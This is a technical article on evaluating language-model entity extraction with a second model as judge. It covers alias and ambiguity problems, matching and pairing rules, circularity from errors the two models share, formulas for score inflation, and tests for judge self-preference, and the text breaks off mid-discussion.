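# Using a language model to judge whether another model's extracted names are correct: circularity, validation and safeguards

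## Why extracted names need a judge, and what makes the judgement circular

Information extraction turns text into structured records, often lists of names such as the people in a news archive, the companies in a stack of contracts, or the compounds in a chemistry paper. Language models now do much of this work from written instructions. To find out how much of a list is correct, evaluators compare it with reference answers, often using a second language model. The resulting score may measure correctness, or it may measure little more than agreement between the two models.

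An *entity* is the real thing a name stands for, such as a person, organisation, place or compound. A *mention* is a stretch of text that refers to an entity. The *extractor* is the system under test, and the *gold list* contains the reference answers. A *judge* is a language model that decides whether the extractor's output is correct.

Take the sentence "Bob Smith, who ran Boeing's plant in Everett, joins Airbus in Toulouse on Monday." Suppose an annotator has compiled the gold list from official registers, so that it reads: Robert J. Smith, The Boeing Company, Everett, Airbus, Toulouse. The extractor returns four names: Bob Smith, Boeing, Everett, Monday. Three of these are right (true positives), one is wrong (a false positive), and two entities are missing (false negatives). Three measures follow:

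- Precision, the share of extracted names that are correct: 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of gold entities that the extractor found: 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

Some studies count words or word pieces instead of whole names, which gives long names more weight than short ones. *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a comparison on Marathi text, does this.

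All these figures depend on an earlier decision about which extracted names match which gold names. If only identical strings count, Everett is the only match in the example, and precision drops to 0.25, recall to 0.20 and F1 to 0.22, even though the extractor's output has not changed. *RedactionBench* (2026) reports that strict F1, which applies this rule, is still the dominant measure in research on finding names in text.

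### One entity with many names, one name with many entities

"Bob Smith" and "Robert J. Smith" are *aliases*, different names for the same entity. The opposite problem is the *ambiguous mention*, a name that could refer to more than one entity. How often this happens varies a good deal between collections. In the place-name data of *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), 3.4% of distinct strings referred to more than one place. *CADEL* (2026) reports that a single string in Japanese administrative documents could bring up around 80 candidate entries.

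Forgiving aliases makes errors of ambiguity easier to miss. Suppose the archive also contains a Robert K. Smith. Any rule loose enough to accept "Bob Smith" for Robert J. will accept it for Robert K. as well, unless the rule also uses the surrounding text. Intermediate rules can fail both ways. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) uses a relaxed test that accepts two names when either string contains the other. Applied to the Smiths, that test would let plain "Smith" match both men and would still reject "Bob Smith" for either. (The Japanese study compares names only within one sentence and one category, which limits the damage there.)

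Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, saw the same trade-off when they checked 1,688 machine-generated answers by hand. Exact matching rejected 102 answers that people accepted, as with "Mt. Everest" for "Mount Everest". An older learned model of answer similarity, applied to a different kind of data from its training data, disagreed with people 702 times, most often on answers that were close in meaning but different, as when it accepted "Thursday" for "Wednesday".

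Identical names can also belong to different people. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, describe two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and different identity numbers, yet a rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum. Over the whole test, that matcher had a recall of 99.4% and a precision of 84.5%, partly because its operators prefer false alarms to missed matches. The best language model, GPT-4o, reached about 99% on both, but it received entire records, including identity numbers, while a judge of extracted names may have only two strings to compare. Even richer records can mislead a judge. In an example from *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), a language model matched the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* to the franchise of the same name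 with a confidence of 8 out of 10.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) guards against this by instructing its judge not to give credit for facts about "a same-name individual". *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) instead disregards disambiguation information when it scores extracted facts. Wrong mergers are also harder to notice than wrongly rejected aliases. In the name registry of *Evaluation Cards* (2026), people review names without a match, and the designers keep the list of removable suffixes short to avoid merging distinct entities. A wrongly rejected alias therefore reaches a reviewer, but a wrong merger counts as a success, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

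### How much exact matching misses

Two studies measured the undercount in question answering, a related task in which most answers are short. Both predate current models, but the matching problem has not changed.

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, began with a system that answered "Tim Cook" when asked for the head of Apple and got no credit, because the gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook". They added aliases from Freebase, a large knowledge base, as further gold answers. For TriviaQA, one of their three question sets, they instead used Wikipedia aliases that TriviaQA's makers had already released. They then read fifty answers per set whose grade had changed from wrong to right.

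| Question set | Gold answers with a listed alias | Exact match before | Exact match with aliases | Changed answers that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.6% | 34.9% | 36.4% | 48 of 50 |
| TriviaQA | 88.0% | 49.9% | 54.7% | 50 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 32.2% | 18.9% | 19.6% | 47 of 50 |

The gain is largest on TriviaQA, which is the most similar of the three datasets to a list of extracted names because 93% of its answers are entities. The gain also depends on the source of the aliases. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Wikipedia's list added 4.8 points and Freebase's added 2.4. The human check supports the answers that were accepted because of an alias, but it could not show how many correct answers were still marked wrong because an alias was missing.

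Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, ran twelve systems on 301 questions and had two annotators judge all 1,490 distinct answers, with a third to settle disagreements. The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact matching had rejected. Of these, 50.3% gave the gold answer in different words, 20.6% answered questions with several valid answers, 15.0% were more or less specific than the gold answer, and about 14% were due to ambiguous questions or mistakes in the gold answers.

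Accuracy rose by 24 points on average, but the gains were uneven. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered without worked examples, went from 12.6% to 71.4%, and the system that had led under exact matching lost first place. Most of that gain does not apply to names, because InstructGPT tended to reply in long sentences, which can never exactly match a short gold string. Variant names for one entity, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", made up about 46 of the 493 cases (9.3%). For lists of names, the few points that Si and colleagues found on TriviaQA are probably a better guide, though only as a lower bound.

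### Why alias tables run out

An alias table maps each known name to its entity. It works very well on the aliases it contains. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* inserted new place-name aliases into an exact table, which then put the right place first in 93.7% of cases. The weakness is coverage. *IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) collected 12,337 entities from oral histories, all with entries in the public database Wikidata, and found an alias for only 51.2%. In the sanctions data of Smith and colleagues, 13.8% of records list an alias. Aliases helped more on the validation part of CoNLL, a standard data set, where *Low-Rank Subspaces for Unsupervised Entity Linking* (2021) added them to string matching and raised the share of mentions with the right entity among the candidates from 76% to 87%.

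A longer table would help, but writers keep producing names that no table has, such as misspellings, transliterations, initials, and abbreviations defined in a single document. A table also holds no context, so the one in *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) puts the city ahead of the person for "Paris", whichever one the text refers to.

Evaluators use a language model as a judge because it can recognise equivalent names that nobody has listed as equivalent. For example, it can accept "the Boeing Company" for "Boeing" (*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, 2026). *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the judge only when exact matching fails, to decide whether both names refer to the same person. *From archive to resource* (2026), which extracts data from old study reports, calculates precision, recall and F1 directly from the judge's verdicts.

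There is a good case for using a language model as the judge. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. Exact matching had an average correlation of 0.22 with the human verdicts, while the best of three language-model judges had 0.85. That judge's correlation was 0.86 for names and 0.77 for places, but only 0.35 for job titles. A language model is also not always worth its cost. On a benchmark of product listings, *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) measured an F1 of 0.950 for a simple word-overlap rule and 0.948 for a language model.

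### What circularity means

When a language model decides which names match, the score depends on that model's mistakes as well as the extractor's. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a paper about search engines, describes circularity as a feedback loop between the evaluator's assumptions and the design of the system. Its simplest example uses no language model, only BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keyword. If evaluators declared BM25's top ten results to be the relevant ones, BM25 would earn a perfect score that nobody would believe.

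For extracted names, *circularity* is dependence of the judge's verdict on the extractor's output or errors by a route other than the truth. The verdict has to depend on the name under review, of course. The test is whether any link to the extractor remains once the truth about that name is fixed. Let Y be 1 if a candidate name is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let D be 1 if the extractor returned it, and let J be 1 if the judge accepts it. The judge is independent of the extractor when

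P(J = 1 | Y, D) = P(J = 1 | Y).

If the judge's errors are independent of the extractor's, the judge is equally likely to accept a wrong name whether or not the extractor returned it. If the judge is more likely to accept the wrong names that the extractor did return, the score overstates the extractor's accuracy. This can happen even if neither model influenced the other, because some cases are hard for both. For example, both models can confuse two men called Khalid Mehmood.

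A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors are ordinary ones or ones it shares with the extractor. Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 names, of which 800 are correct, so its true precision is 80%. Judge A accepts 90% of correct names and 10% of wrong ones, whatever their source. It therefore accepts 720 correct names and 20 wrong ones, which gives a *judged precision* (the share of extracted names that the judge accepts) of 74%. Judge B accepts all 800 correct names and half of the 200 wrong ones, for a judged precision of 90%. Both judges are right about 900 names, so their overall accuracy is the same. If B rejects 95% of wrong names from other sources, a trial on those names would rank B above A, even though B misses half of this extractor's errors and A misses only 10%.

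Real judges show both patterns. In *GRID* (2026), which extracts relations from security reports, human reviewers rejected 12.4% of the items that the judge had accepted as correct extractions and accepted 27.9% of those it had rejected. Errors in both directions are compatible with an independent judge, but only separate error rates for each extractor could show whether the judge was independent. Kamalloo and colleagues' results are more suggestive of dependence. With InstructGPT as the judge, scores for the twelve systems were on average 2.9 points below the human ones. The two largest gaps were both on InstructGPT's own answers, which it scored 5.7 points too high when it had answered without examples and 8.0 points too low when it had answered with them. If these gaps do reflect dependence, then dependence need not favour the extractor.

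*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a language model judging a language model's output is circular by construction, and that no calibration can fix this. That claim is too strong for name matching. We can measure how much a judge's verdict depends on the extractor after accounting for whether the name is correct, and for a particular pair of models that dependence may be large, small or absent.

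A gold list made by people helps, but it does not guarantee an independent judgement. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong entities and had judges grade against the replacements. With random replacements on PopQA, a set made up largely of "who" questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.0% to 70.9%, while the newer GPT-5's fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. The drop nearly vanished when the replacement matched what the judge had learned in training. Gold lists are seldom this wrong, but a judge can evidently follow its training instead of the reference, and the extractor may have learned the same things.

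The judgement can become circular in three ways. The extractor and the judge may share errors because they are the same model or were trained on much the same text. The judge may receive the extractor's decision along with the names, which may sway its verdict. Or the judge may be assessing its own work, because developers have already used it to correct the extractor's output, as in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), or to write the gold list.

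## How a language model turns a list of names into a score

Most pipelines for scoring extracted names normalise the strings, compare them by exact or approximate rules, send the remaining names to a language model, pair accepted names with gold names, and then count the results. The language model is a *matcher*, a judge that decides only whether two names refer to the same entity. Depending on the design, it may receive two names without context, the whole gold list, a description of the entity or the source document. It also always draws on what it learned in training.

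An invented example shows how much these choices matter. The gold list for a news report contains International Business Machines, Delta Holdings Ltd, Robert J. Smith, Robert Smith Jr. and Department of Trade. The extractor returns IBM, Delta Air Lines, Bob Smith, Robert Smith and Trade Ministry. The report uses "Delta" to mean Delta Holdings, but the extractor wrongly expanded it to Delta Air Lines. It also missed Robert Smith Jr., because "Bob Smith" and "Robert Smith" both refer to Robert J. Smith.

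| Extracted name | What the document refers to | Verdict of a careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | International Business Machines | Correct |
| Delta Air Lines | Delta Holdings Ltd | Wrong company |
| Bob Smith | Robert J. Smith | Correct |
| Robert Smith | Robert J. Smith | Duplicate of Bob Smith |
| Trade Ministry | Department of Trade | Correct |

A careful reader therefore credits three of the five names.

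### Normalising and comparing strings

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list every member of a closed set, such as the 88 constellations. Its software splits each answer at commas, semicolons and line breaks, strips list markers and removes duplicates. It then unifies variant character codes, collapses spaces, converts to lower case where the script allows it, removes trailing punctuation, and looks for identical strings. Exact matching finds none in the example, so the score is 0 of 5.

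Even these simple steps can determine whether two names count as the same. Splitting at commas would turn "Delta Holdings, Ltd" into two items. A normaliser that dropped "Jr." as well as "Ltd" would match "Robert Smith" to "Robert Smith Jr.", a different man. In a pipeline like Zhang and colleagues', no later step would correct this false match, because the matcher receives only the names that the rules failed to match.

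Approximate matching tolerates small differences in spelling. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark for extracting structured records from PDF files, accept a similarity of 0.8 in fields that use this test. After lower-casing and trimming the final full stop, "robert smith" is three characters short of "robert j. smith" and also three short of "robert smith jr". Both gold names are 15 characters long, so the similarity is the same for each:

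1 − 3/15 = 0.80.

The name passes, but the measure doesn't identify which Smith it refers to. The other four names fall well below the threshold, including IBM and Trade Ministry, which are correct. Approximate matching therefore gives the list a score of 1 out of 5.

Ferguson and colleagues let whoever defines a field choose how to score it, for instance by exact string match for an identifier and by a language model for a company name. That person can also give the model instructions, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent. This makes the rule explicit, but somebody has to foresee each case.

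### What the matcher receives

In *KnowledgeBerg*, the matcher is Qwen3-30B, an open model. Its prompt contains the gold list and the extracted names that the rules left over, but not the question or any document. It returns true or false for each of these names. Its instructions are to accept aliases, abbreviations, translations and minor spelling variants, to reject different entities, and to return false if unsure.

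The rule about doubt is sensible, but it cannot supply missing information. In the example, a lenient matcher accepts all five names, scoring 5 of 5, because "Delta" appears in both company names, Bob is short for Robert, and "Robert Smith" is a plausible short form of Robert Smith Jr. A cautious matcher might accept only IBM and Trade Ministry, scoring 2 of 5, because nothing in the lists shows which Smith the report refers to. Either matcher could reach the correct score of 3 only by luck.

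Showing the matcher a whole gold list also gives it more chances to make a false match. If it has a 1% chance of matching a wrong name to each gold name, independently, the chance of at least one false match on a list of n names is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 11% for 12 names, the median length of the lists in *KnowledgeBerg*, and 80% for 161 names, the longest. Most real gold names are nothing like the name under review, so the true increase should be smaller, but it is closer to this calculation for lists full of similar names, such as those of a family or a corporate group.

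In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) study when a question-answering system should revise a draft answer, so they need to know whether each version is right. They use a narrower comparison, giving their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, only the question, the answer's accepted aliases and one candidate, without the passages the system retrieved. The prompt tells the judge to accept abbreviations and equivalent names but reject related entities, partial overlaps, and broader or narrower answers. The judge also names the alias it matched, which makes a wrong verdict easier to trace.

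This judge can return four verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent, ambiguous and invalid. Only "equivalent" earns credit, so an ambiguous answer counts as wrong. Across the drafts and three sets of revisions, the judge returned "ambiguous" for only two of 103,480 answers. Perhaps few answers were really ambiguous, since the question usually narrows down who or what is meant, but the judge may also seldom return that verdict even when it applies. An evaluator who relies on it to catch uncertain names should check whether their judge ever returns it. The choice of model affected scores more than the ambiguous option did. With the same prompt, a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points fewer answers.

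A matcher for extracted names could use the same four verdicts, but its input would be different. The aliases in *Return or Revise?* all refer to one answer, so the judge never has to choose between two gold entities. A name matcher would have to choose between the two Smiths in the example, and if it couldn't see the document, "ambiguous" would be the right verdict on "Robert Smith".

NameRank, the recognition score in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measures how many of 36 models can state a specific fact about a given person, product or other entity. To help the judge detect namesakes, it provides a short description (role, employer and field) and a reference profile along with the name and the model's response. The judge rejects responses about a namesake. It can also reject a claim using any of its own knowledge, but it can credit a claim only after verifying it against the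 profile or its own reliable knowledge. For competition medallists, about whom a model is unlikely to have reliable knowledge, the judge may credit only facts in the profile or major, widely documented achievements.

The study also ran 41 fictional people and products through the same procedure, and they scored about 0.01 on average. This is good evidence that the judge does not reward invention. It is weaker evidence about namesakes, because a fictional person has no real namesake whose biography a model might recite. The design also depends on responses being long enough to contain facts. If the extractor returns only "Robert Smith", the response contains no facts that could conflict with a profile of Robert J.

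The study also regraded 538 responses with judges from other companies. Gemini 3 Flash credited 57% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 credited 58%, and GPT-5.1 credited 42%. For little-known researchers, GPT-5.1 credited 18% and Gemini credited 42%. All three judges ranked the groups of entities in the same order, which is enough for the study because it compares groups. An evaluator who wants to know what share of a list is correct can't rely on this agreement, because changing the judge changes the share.

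An older design edits the extracted names to reflect the matcher's decisions before scoring them. *Entity Extraction from High-Level Corruption Schemes via Large Language Models* (Koletsis, Varlamis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small benchmark of 15 news articles about financial crime, naming 84 individuals and 128 organisations. For organisations only, a second model call receives the extracted list and the gold list, but not the article, and returns a table of the names that match. The software then replaces each matched name in the extracted list with its gold form, so that "FBI" becomes the full name of the bureau, and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the edited list.

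By the time the last step compares strings for an exact match, the model has already decided which ones will be identical. Using the matcher raised F1 on organisations from 0.209 to 0.458 for spaCy, a widely used software library that served as the baseline. Some of that gain surely comes from legitimate aliases, but the two scores alone cannot show how much came from wrong matches. Koletsis and colleagues ran the comparison only for spaCy, so it is unknown how much the matcher contributed to the language models' scores, the best of which was 0.823.

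| Design | Gold information in the prompt | Source document in the prompt | Treatment of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang and colleagues) | Whole gold list | No | Reject |
| *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh and colleagues) | Question and aliases of one answer | No | "Ambiguous", which counts as wrong |
| NameRank (*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*) | Description and profile of one entity | No | No credit without verification |
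| Corruption benchmark (Koletsis and colleagues) | Whole gold list of organisations | No | No instruction |

None of these judges reads a source document. This is not a problem for *KnowledgeBerg* and NameRank, because the models they test answer from memory. But in extraction, the document determines what a name refers to. The corruption benchmark is the only one of the four that scores extraction, and its matcher used only the names.

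### Pairing each name with one gold name

Once the matcher has accepted some names, the pipeline has to prevent two of them from being matched to the same gold entity. Zhang and colleagues pair the names after judging them. The software keeps the pairs that the rules found, then assigns each name the matcher accepted to at most one gold name.

This step can miss duplicates because the matcher's output records only that a name matched something on the gold list, not which gold name it matched. Suppose the matcher correctly recognises both "Bob Smith" and "Robert Smith" as Robert J. Smith and marks both as true. If the software then assigns each accepted name any gold name that is still free, it pairs the second Smith with Robert Smith Jr. or Delta Holdings, and the count is four. Asking the matcher to return the gold name as well would fix this.

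*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) pairs extracted items with gold items before a language model grades them. Its benchmark asks factual questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. The software counts the words each extracted item shares with each gold item, and a standard assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. The language model then grades each pair as correct or incorrect, and unpaired extracted items count as incorrect. For two lists of five, grading every combination would take 25 model calls, while pairing first takes five. *SCRIBES* (2025) and *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* also pair extracted facts before grading them.

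Word overlap is a poor guide to aliases, however. "IBM" shares no word with any gold name in the example, and the algorithm pairs it with "International Business Machines" only because both are left over after the other names are matched. If the extracted list also contained "BA" and the gold list "British Airways", the algorithm would have no overlap to use for these four names and might pair "IBM" with "British Airways" and "BA" with "International Business Machines". The language model would correctly reject both pairs, and two correct extractions would count as errors.

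Word overlap produces a tie for the Smiths. "Robert Smith" shares two words with each gold Smith and "Bob Smith" shares one, so both possible pairings have the same total. With the document, a grader would accept one pair and reject the other under either pairing, which gives the correct count of three. Without it, a lenient grader would probably accept both pairs. The rule of one partner per name doesn't prevent this, because the gold list has a second Smith available to match.

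A language model can also do the pairing itself. For lists of records, Ferguson and colleagues give their judge the gold items, the extracted items and the criteria for each field. The judge returns the matched pairs, the gold items that the extractor missed, and the extracted items that match nothing. This avoids the problem with "IBM" and "BA", since the model can match items by meaning. It also means that the model does nearly all of the evaluation, because the counts follow directly from its output.

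Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran warn against asking a judge for one verdict on a whole list. They found that such verdicts correlate poorly with human evaluation, and they argue that a judge tends to accept the list when most of its entries look plausible. The warning may not apply to matchers that see the full list but return a verdict for each name.

### Counting

Precision, recall and F1 follow from the number of matched pairs. The example gives a wide range of scores from one unchanged list:

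| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Edit distance, threshold 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Careful reader, one partner per name | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful reader, duplicates merged before counting | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Careful reader, duplicates allowed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Lenient matcher without the document | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

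The three middle rows use the same judgements about which person each name refers to. They differ only in whether a second name for Robert J. Smith is counted as an error, left out of the count or counted as correct. Each convention is defensible, since a duplicate is a fault in a list of distinct people but not in a list of every mention. Papers that report precision for extracted names should state which convention they use, because the choice changes the result by 20 points in this example.

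A single false match inflates both precision and recall. When the matcher accepts Delta Air Lines for Delta Holdings Ltd, it turns a false positive into a true positive and also counts a company the model missed as found. Precision and recall both rise from 0.60 to 0.80. Because they remain equal, an evaluator comparing the two would see nothing unusual.

### How well models match records

Current models can match records very accurately when the records contain enough information. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Abt-Buy, a benchmark of product listings from two catalogues. On 2,194 pairs, half of them true matches, the model had a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.902, which implies about one false match and 107 missed matches.

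Product listings are easier to match than bare names because their titles usually contain brand names and model numbers that recur almost word for word in the other catalogue. This is also why the simple word-overlap rule did equally well. Shrestha drew the wrong pairs at random, which made them easy too, since two random products seldom resemble each other. The difficult wrong pairs in a name list are the similar ones, such as Robert J. Smith and Robert Smith Jr.

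Shrestha notes that another study reached an F1 of 0.849 on the benchmark's full test set, against 0.948 here, and attributes the gap to that set's imbalance, with 1,028 matches and 8,547 non-matches. But imbalance alone explains little of the gap, because if the error rates stayed the same, eight times as many non-matches would add about seven false matches and F1 would still be near 0.945. Harder non-matches, or differences in the model and prompt, probably account for most of the drop. A precision of 0.999 is therefore best read as what a matcher can achieve on clearly labelled products, and measuring its performance on names requires an audit on names.

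Better instructions don't reliably fix the errors either. Shrestha told the model to prioritize shared product codes and tested the new prompt on 67 pairs the model had got wrong and 50 controls. With the new prompt, the model corrected 28 of the errors but got one control wrong. On all 2,194 pairs, however, recall fell from 0.902 to 0.846. Repeating the question helped very little, because the model mostly made the same errors each time. On a sample of 200 pairs, five runs agreed 99.7% of the time, and a majority vote raised F1 from 0.969 to 0.974.

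## Shared errors and self-preference

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so an extractor and a judge built on the same model, or on models trained on similar text, may get the same names wrong. The judge then accepts errors it should catch, and the precision estimated from its judgments can be higher than the true precision.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose an extractor returns N names and a share a of them is correct, so a is its true precision. The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of correct names that it accepts. Its *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong names that it accepts. The judge therefore accepts a·s·N correct names and (1 − a)·f·N wrong ones. Dividing the total by N gives judged precision:

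q = a·s + (1 − a)·f.

Subtracting the true precision gives the inflation:

q − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − s).

A judge raises an extractor's score by accepting wrong names and lowers it by rejecting correct ones. In the invented example below, the judge accepts 95% of correct names from both extractors, but it shares many of extractor A's errors and few of extractor B's.

| | Extractor A | Extractor B |
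|---|---|---|
| True precision, a | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity, s | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate, f | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Correct names accepted, a·s | 0.760 | 0.798 |
| Wrong names accepted, (1 − a)·f | 0.120 | 0.016 |
| Judged precision, q | 0.880 | 0.814 |
| Inflation, q − a | +0.080 | −0.026 |

Extractor B is 4 points better than A, but its judged precision is 6.6 points lower, so an evaluator choosing between them on that measure would pick the worse extractor.

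This reversal happens only because f differs between the extractors. In this example, any f above 0.27 for A is enough to cause it. If s and f were the same for both, the difference between their scores would be the true difference multiplied by (s − f), so the better extractor would stay ahead as long as the judge accepted correct names more often than wrong ones. Even with f at 0.60 for both, B would score 0.894 and A 0.880, so the gap would shrink from 4 points to 1.4 but the order would still be right.

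A judge that accepts only 10% of B's wrong names could still have a false acceptance rate f of 0.60 on A's. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of ordinary errors and every error that rests on a confusion it shares with the extractor. Then f reaches 0.60 when about 56% of A's wrong names come from shared confusions, which is plausible if A and the judge are the same model.

Inflation cannot exceed 1 − a, so it shrinks as extractors improve. If an extractor has a true precision of 0.95 and the judge accepts every one of its errors, the score is 0.9525, which is almost right. The scores can still rank extractors wrongly. A better extractor with a precision of 0.97 and an f of 0.10 would score 0.9245 and rank below the first. An evaluator who has measured s and f for each extractor can solve the first equation for a and correct the scores.

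### Why ambiguous names are the weak point

Most of the wrong names an extractor produces are a language model's best reading of the text, so another language model is likely to find them plausible too.

In the invented news report, "Delta" meant Delta Holdings, but the extractor wrote Delta Air Lines, presumably because the airline is much more common in training text. If the gold list contains the full name, Delta Holdings Ltd, the judge has a clear reason to reject the airline. But if an annotator copied the name as it appears in the report, the gold entry is just "Delta", and the judge has to infer which company that is. If it has learned the same association as the extractor, it will probably accept the wrong company. Showing the judge the report may not help, since the extractor also had the report and still got the name wrong.

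Models can also mistake an obscure person for a famous one with the same name or profession. IRC-Bench, a benchmark by Aperstein and colleagues, tests whether models can identify an entity that a memoir describes without naming. One wrong answer was Jack Johnson, a famous boxer, when the correct answer was Lou Ambers, a less famous one. With five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o identified 45% of organisations and 44% of places but only 24% of people. Between 13.5% and 25.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and prompt, were closely related to the right one, such as Okinawa for Iwo Jima. These rates don't apply to name extraction, because guessing from clues is harder than extracting a name from a page. But a closely related wrong name is harder for a judge to catch than an unrelated one.

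Testing the judge on randomly drawn wrong names, like the random product pairs in Shrestha's test, would underestimate f because they would include few such cases.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes across more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. This restriction matters because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

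On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate. Some of this agreement surely comes from the questions, since test writers include tempting wrong options that would attract people too. This makes no difference for a judge, because f rises whatever the reason for the shared mistake.

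When two models both answer a question wrongly, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy agree on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Having the same provider adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, the same provider adds 6.6, and the same base architecture adds 7.6. A judge from another family may therefore share fewer errors with the model it checks, but two strong models from different companies can still share many. Company names are also an unreliable guide to whether models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim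 and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

They then tested how shared errors affect a judge's ratings. They used the most accurate model from each provider as the judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's, rather than the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially those from their own provider, and underrated more accurate models.

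Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, and when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on HELM.

| Share of all questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right | 65% | 78% |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Model wrong, judge right | 15% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 8% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9% | 4.8% |
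| True accuracy of the model | 70% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 74% | 82.8% |

The weaker model gains 9 points from errors it shares with the judge and loses 5 points where it is right and the judge is wrong. The stronger model has fewer errors to share and is right more often where the judge is wrong, so it loses 7.2 points overall.

A gold list helps a judge a great deal because it lets the judge credit correct names that it could not have found itself. The judge doesn't need to know who ran a factory in Everett to see that "Bob Smith" fits Robert J. Smith. Kim and colleagues' judges had no reference answers, so their results are best read as showing what happens when a judge relies entirely on its own knowledge. A gold list does not remove that reliance altogether. GPT-4o still drew on its training when it graded against references that contradicted it. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring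 error rates for each pair of model and judge against true answers, which is sound advice for names as well.

### Separating self-preference from shared errors

*Self-preference* means that a judge scores its own model's output higher than the output's quality warrants. A judge can also score its own model higher for other reasons. The model's list may be better, or the judge may make the same mistake as the extractor. If both wrongly take "Delta" to mean the airline, for instance, the judge would accept Delta Air Lines from any extractor.

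Evaluators can separate the possible reasons a judge favors names extracted by its own model. Comparing acceptance rates only among wrong names excludes any preference due to the names being correct. Presenting the same wrong name as another model's output then shows whether authorship affects the verdict. The reason matters because hiding the author may reduce self-preference but does not correct a false belief that the judge and the extractor share.

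A judge can also appear to prefer its own model's answers because it makes more mistakes on hard cases, and some of those mistakes happen to favour that model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the experiments of four influential papers on self-preference and added a matched control group. The judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained. For extracted names, the equivalent control compares a judge's f on its own model's wrong names with its f on equally difficult wrong names from other extractors.

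Bare names leave little room for self-preference. If two extractors both return "Delta Air Lines" and the rest of the prompt is the same, the judge receives identical text and, apart from random variation, will give the same verdict. It could favour its own output only if something revealed which model produced the name, such as a habitual way of writing company names, an attached explanation or a label.

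*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested outputs that, like bare names, carry no writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times. All ten then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. A simple classifier identified the source 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the selections still differed by model.

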